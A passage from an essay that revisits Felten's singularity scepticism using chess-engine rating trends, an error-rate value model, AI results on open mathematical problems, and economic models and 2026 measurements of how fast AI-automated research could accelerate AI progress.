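| Points gained per year, 2021–2026 | 25 | 11 | 14 |

For almost four years the ratings rose faster than Felten's 50 points a year, even though the hardware stayed the same. The largest jump at the shortest time limit, 168 points, came in 2020 with version 12, which introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. After 2021, growth fell to between a seventh and a quarter of its earlier rate. Felten correctly predicted a slowdown, but it came later than the "couple of years" he allowed, and the ratings have not gone completely flat.

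Stockfish's developers report larger gains. They say version 18 is up to 46 points stronger than version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses. They say version 19 is up to 44 points stronger still and wins over three times as many pairs as it loses. The Computer Chess Index puts version 18 only 10 to 31 points ahead of version 17. Matches between a program and its predecessor tend to exaggerate progress. Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in such matches but only 379 on a list that compares many programs.

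Draws explain how such lopsided results can produce only a small lead in rating points. Suppose one program wins 8 games out of 100, loses 2 and draws 90. It scores 53%, which corresponds to a lead of 21 points. With the same four-to-one ratio of wins to losses and no draws, it would lead by 241 points. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, so as programs improve, more games end in draws and rating differences shrink. Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues for this reason that ratings will peak at around 4000. One of his readers puts the limit at 3700 to 3800.

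The slowdown in chess is weak evidence about tasks with more room for improvement. In 2017, DeepMind's programs for Go and shogi were more than 1,500 rating points above the best human players, while AlphaZero's lead in chess was less than 700. Regan attributes the difference to the many draws in chess. Machine design may also have a ceiling, but we can't infer from chess how far above human ability it is.

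### The value of fewer errors

Felten's fourth post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, contains the model in which people do a task until the AI makes fewer errors than they do. People's error rate is constant, while the AI's falls exponentially and drops below theirs at time t*. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one is worth W, and whoever does the task has an error rate of e, the average decision is worth R − (R − W)e.

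Suppose a right answer earns $10 and a wrong one loses $10. People are wrong 5% of the time, while the AI is wrong 20% of the time at first and halves its error rate every two years.

| Year | AI error rate | Value of 1,000 decisions | AI decisions per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $9,000 (people) | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | $9,000 (people) | 10 |
| 4 (t*) | 5% | $9,000 | 20 |
| 6 | 2.5% | $9,500 (AI) | 40 |
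| 8 | 1.25% | $9,750 (AI) | 80 |
| 10 | 0.625% | $9,875 (AI) | 160 |

The value can never exceed $10,000, but the last column tracks the same progress with a measure that doubles every two years and has no upper limit. Ord's rule doesn't apply to these two measures because they don't both grow without bound.

Felten acknowledges that this account is incomplete, because a better solution to one task may help with others, and people may use a service more once it improves. The effect on other tasks can be large. Suppose a job requires 100 correct decisions in a row, with independent errors that nobody corrects. People who are wrong 5% of the time complete 0.6% of such jobs. The AI does no better in year 4, but it completes 8% in year 6, 28% in year 8 and 53% in year 10. In this example, most of the benefit comes well after the AI has become better than people at single decisions.

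### Open-ended work

The model assumes a fixed kind of question that people already answer fairly well. Nobody has yet solved an open mathematical problem, so the human error rate on such problems has been 100%. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its AI system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the system fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A system that fails on more than nine-tenths of its cases would be useless for recognising images. In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time if someone catches the mistake, and a correct proof is useful however many attempts came before it.

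In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The sudden rise resembles the step in Felten's model, but the flat part after the step fits mathematics less well. A fixed list of 100 problems must run out, but mathematics has no known equivalent of 100% accuracy. It is also cumulative, as djbinder notes, since a theorem stays proved and later work can build on it.

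The count doesn't measure how fast the underlying ability grew. If many famous problems are about equally hard, a steadily improving system would solve none of them for years and then many at once. The count also doesn't measure practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could put some of them to use. This fits Felten's view that it is hard to turn computing power into things people care about, but not his error-rate model, in which most of the benefit arrives soon after the machine overtakes people.

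## What is known about the returns to AI research

In 2018 Felten wrote that nobody could be sure of the returns to machine design, and he used chess as a guide. Economists and AI forecasters have since studied AI research directly, by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a given set of chips can do. They then ask what would happen if AI systems did the research.

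### How the loop works

Suppose AI systems can do all AI research. If they find a way to run themselves with half the computing power, software efficiency doubles, and twice as many of them can run on the same chips. The larger workforce looks for further improvements, and each one it finds lets more systems run. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

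One equation covers both effects. If S is software efficiency and E is research effort, then

dS/dt = cE^λ S^(1−β)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from parallel effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.7 they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate the others' work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: each doubling of efficiency multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^β.

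When AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The equation becomes dS/dt = kS^(1+λ−β), so the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The same ratio applies to ordinary human research, where efficiency eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort if effort keeps doubling at regular intervals.

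The table shows how long later doublings take if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Growth of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | faster than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | exponential |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 24 months | fourth power of time |
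| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months | linear |

Felten's logarithmic law, applied to software efficiency, would correspond to an r of about one half. His conclusion that growth would be barely faster than linear therefore depends on much weaker returns than his conclusion that there would be no explosion. At r = 0.8, there would still be no explosion, but efficiency would grow about 12,000-fold in 50 years, compared with 51-fold under linear growth.

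The loop can accelerate even if Felten is right that exponentially growing inputs bring only linear gains in performance. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to an AI system's score on some test. At r = 2, the first 10 points take a year, the next 10 take eight and a half months, and the fifth 10 take three months. The gains speed up because the inputs grow at a rising percentage rate in the loop, whereas in chess people increased them at a fairly steady rate. Felten could still object that adding more equally clever researchers can't replace having a cleverer one. The simple model doesn't address this, because it includes the number of researchers but not their ability.

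### Estimates of r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence and concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress significantly. But the estimates behind such conclusions depend heavily on how one measures software progress.

Davidson gives an example in an online comment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that software efficiency doubled every nine months, which would support an r of about 3. But researchers had much more hardware each year and may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale, which they couldn't do on a fixed set of chips. An OpenAI estimate avoids part of this problem by tracking efficiency at a fixed level of skill in image recognition, and it gives a doubling time of 16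 months. Davidson therefore lowers r to 3 × 9/16, or about 1.7. He lowers it further because returns diminish more steeply in most other fields, and software research may come to resemble them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises two more doubts. Most software progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. Much of the measured gain might also come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger, and would help less if computing power stopped growing. The article also describes some analyses of the loop as too conservative, however.

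An even larger uncertainty is how much of the progress comes from researchers and how much from chips. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that software efficiency improves three- to fourfold a year while the research workforce doubles and its hardware grows fourfold. If the extra hardware contributed nothing, r would be between 1.6 and 2. If labour and hardware mattered equally, doubling both would produce between 1.1 and 1.3 doublings of efficiency. Doubling labour alone, as the software loop does, would produce half as many, so r would be between 0.5 and 0.7. The same growth figures are therefore consistent with both an explosion and something close to Felten's forecast.

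Published estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, give a substantial probability that r is above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data are less reliable than most people realise. Counts of research papers miss ideas that came from other fields, and figures for a lab's own staff and chips miss the work of outsiders. The estimate of r depends on how fast effort grew, not on its level, so omitting outsiders does not bias it if their effort grew at the same rate as the lab's. If their effort grew more slowly, the lab's figures overstate the growth of total effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

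### Loops through chips and money

A software loop with an r below 1 could still accelerate with help from other sources, such as better or more plentiful chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, better chip technology alone about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the loops that involve hardware also depend on factories and equipment that take time to build.

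The loops can also reinforce each other. Suppose each doubling of research effort yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but if AI systems do both kinds of research, each doubling of effort expands the AI workforce by 1.2 doublings, and progress speeds up.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in networks of feedback loops. They include an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

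The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, and the six years are counted from that point. Its parameters come from trends in AI progress, so the forecast relies on those trends holding at much higher levels of efficiency, with machines in place of human researchers. If growing hardware contributed more to the trends than the calibration allows, the software loop is weaker than in the simulation. The result does show that an r slightly below 1 in software wouldn't rule out an explosion.

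### Falling research productivity

Thorstad's first argument for scepticism is that new ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept Moore's Law going. Thorstad points out that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't restore the supply of easy ideas.

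The standard model already allows for diminishing returns through β. They prevent acceleration only if they are steep enough, and the semiconductor figures suggest they were not. Thorstad's version of Moore's Law has one doubling every two years, so chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings, so r was around 5. The drug figures look much worse for an explosion, since output per dollar fell more than fortyfold without a comparable improvement in the drugs.

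Thorstad's objection is stronger when applied to the long run. He notes that believers in the singularity expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For that to happen, returns would have to stay high through many rounds of improvement, and a few years of data can't show that they will.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics that Davidson co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version, which needs less demanding assumptions about growth, is nearly as worrying for AI safety. A temporary burst could be large. If r were 2 for ten doublings and then collapsed, efficiency would already have grown a thousandfold, in a little over three years if λ = 1 and the first doubling took one year. People living through such a burst might not care much whether growth was sustained,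 but the burst would not refute Thorstad's claim about sustained growth.

### Chips for experiments

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI systems that do the thinking. If every promising idea needs a large test run, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips. But if careful thought can replace many of those runs, AI systems can continue to improve AI on the same hardware. More efficient software could also reduce the computing power some tests need, although researchers may need ever larger tests as the newest models grow.

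Spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 support opposite answers to whether labour can replace computing power in AI research, depending on how computing power is measured. Labour appears to be a good substitute when the measure is the total number of calculations. When the measure is how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its newest models, labour and experiments appear to be useful only together. The data come from few companies and involve much guesswork, so they don't settle the question. If the second result is right, a shortage of chips could stop the software loop even though earlier growth rates suggested an r above 1.

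Thorstad makes the more general point that bottlenecks, the steps nobody can speed up, limit the pace of the whole process. In Davidson and colleagues' model, such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. Their answer works for tasks that AI systems can take over, but it helps less with a training run that takes three months.

### How many researchers can work at once

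If AI made the research workforce a billion times larger, the standard model with λ = 0.7 implies that progress would be two million times as fast, so a year's work would take 16 seconds. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

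Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore puts a ceiling on how much effort research can use at one time. Better tools can raise the ceiling. A good simulator lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets more of them work on the same project. If such tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

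In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He also lists advantages of AI systems that a count of researchers leaves out. They may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Copies of today's systems are too similar in how they reason, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. However, developers could make future copies more varied.

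Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give different-sized teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, which past growth rates combine.

### The first measurements from inside a lab

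By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for people to observe part of the loop directly. In September, Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous. The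 ratings come from Anthropic's own model, and a share of tasks does not measure speed, because research may hardly go faster if AI takes over a quarter of the tasks but the rest still limit the pace.

The best evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of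 the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. A model's capability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, widens this to between two and three times because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to be four to nine times as productive. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, Cotra thinks they may now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally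 reported being about 12 times as productive, although people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

These figures show that AI has already made AI research considerably faster at one company, but r can't be determined from them. The share of work that Claude led rose very quickly during 2026, and taking over more tasks can accelerate research for a while whatever r is. That acceleration ends once AI does everything. If r is then 0.8 and λ is 1, a lab on fixed chips that has just doubled its speed will be back at its old speed after four more doublings of efficiency. If r is 2, it will keep accelerating until something else stops it. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how efficiency responded to effort with chips and automation held constant. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative.

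### Forecasts that depend on r

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a researcher is, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

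Several simple extrapolations support the first of these forecasts. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations depends on r, because they concern when AI takes over research, not what happens afterward. Lifland and colleagues also use a small model of Davidson's that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software loop accelerates by itself, which is what the disputed estimates of r are about.

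In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which came out before METR's assessment, former Epoch AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected a much longer wait for AI with general human-level ability, until 2045 or later. They found an intelligence explosion implausible but still expected AI to make the world economy double every year or two.
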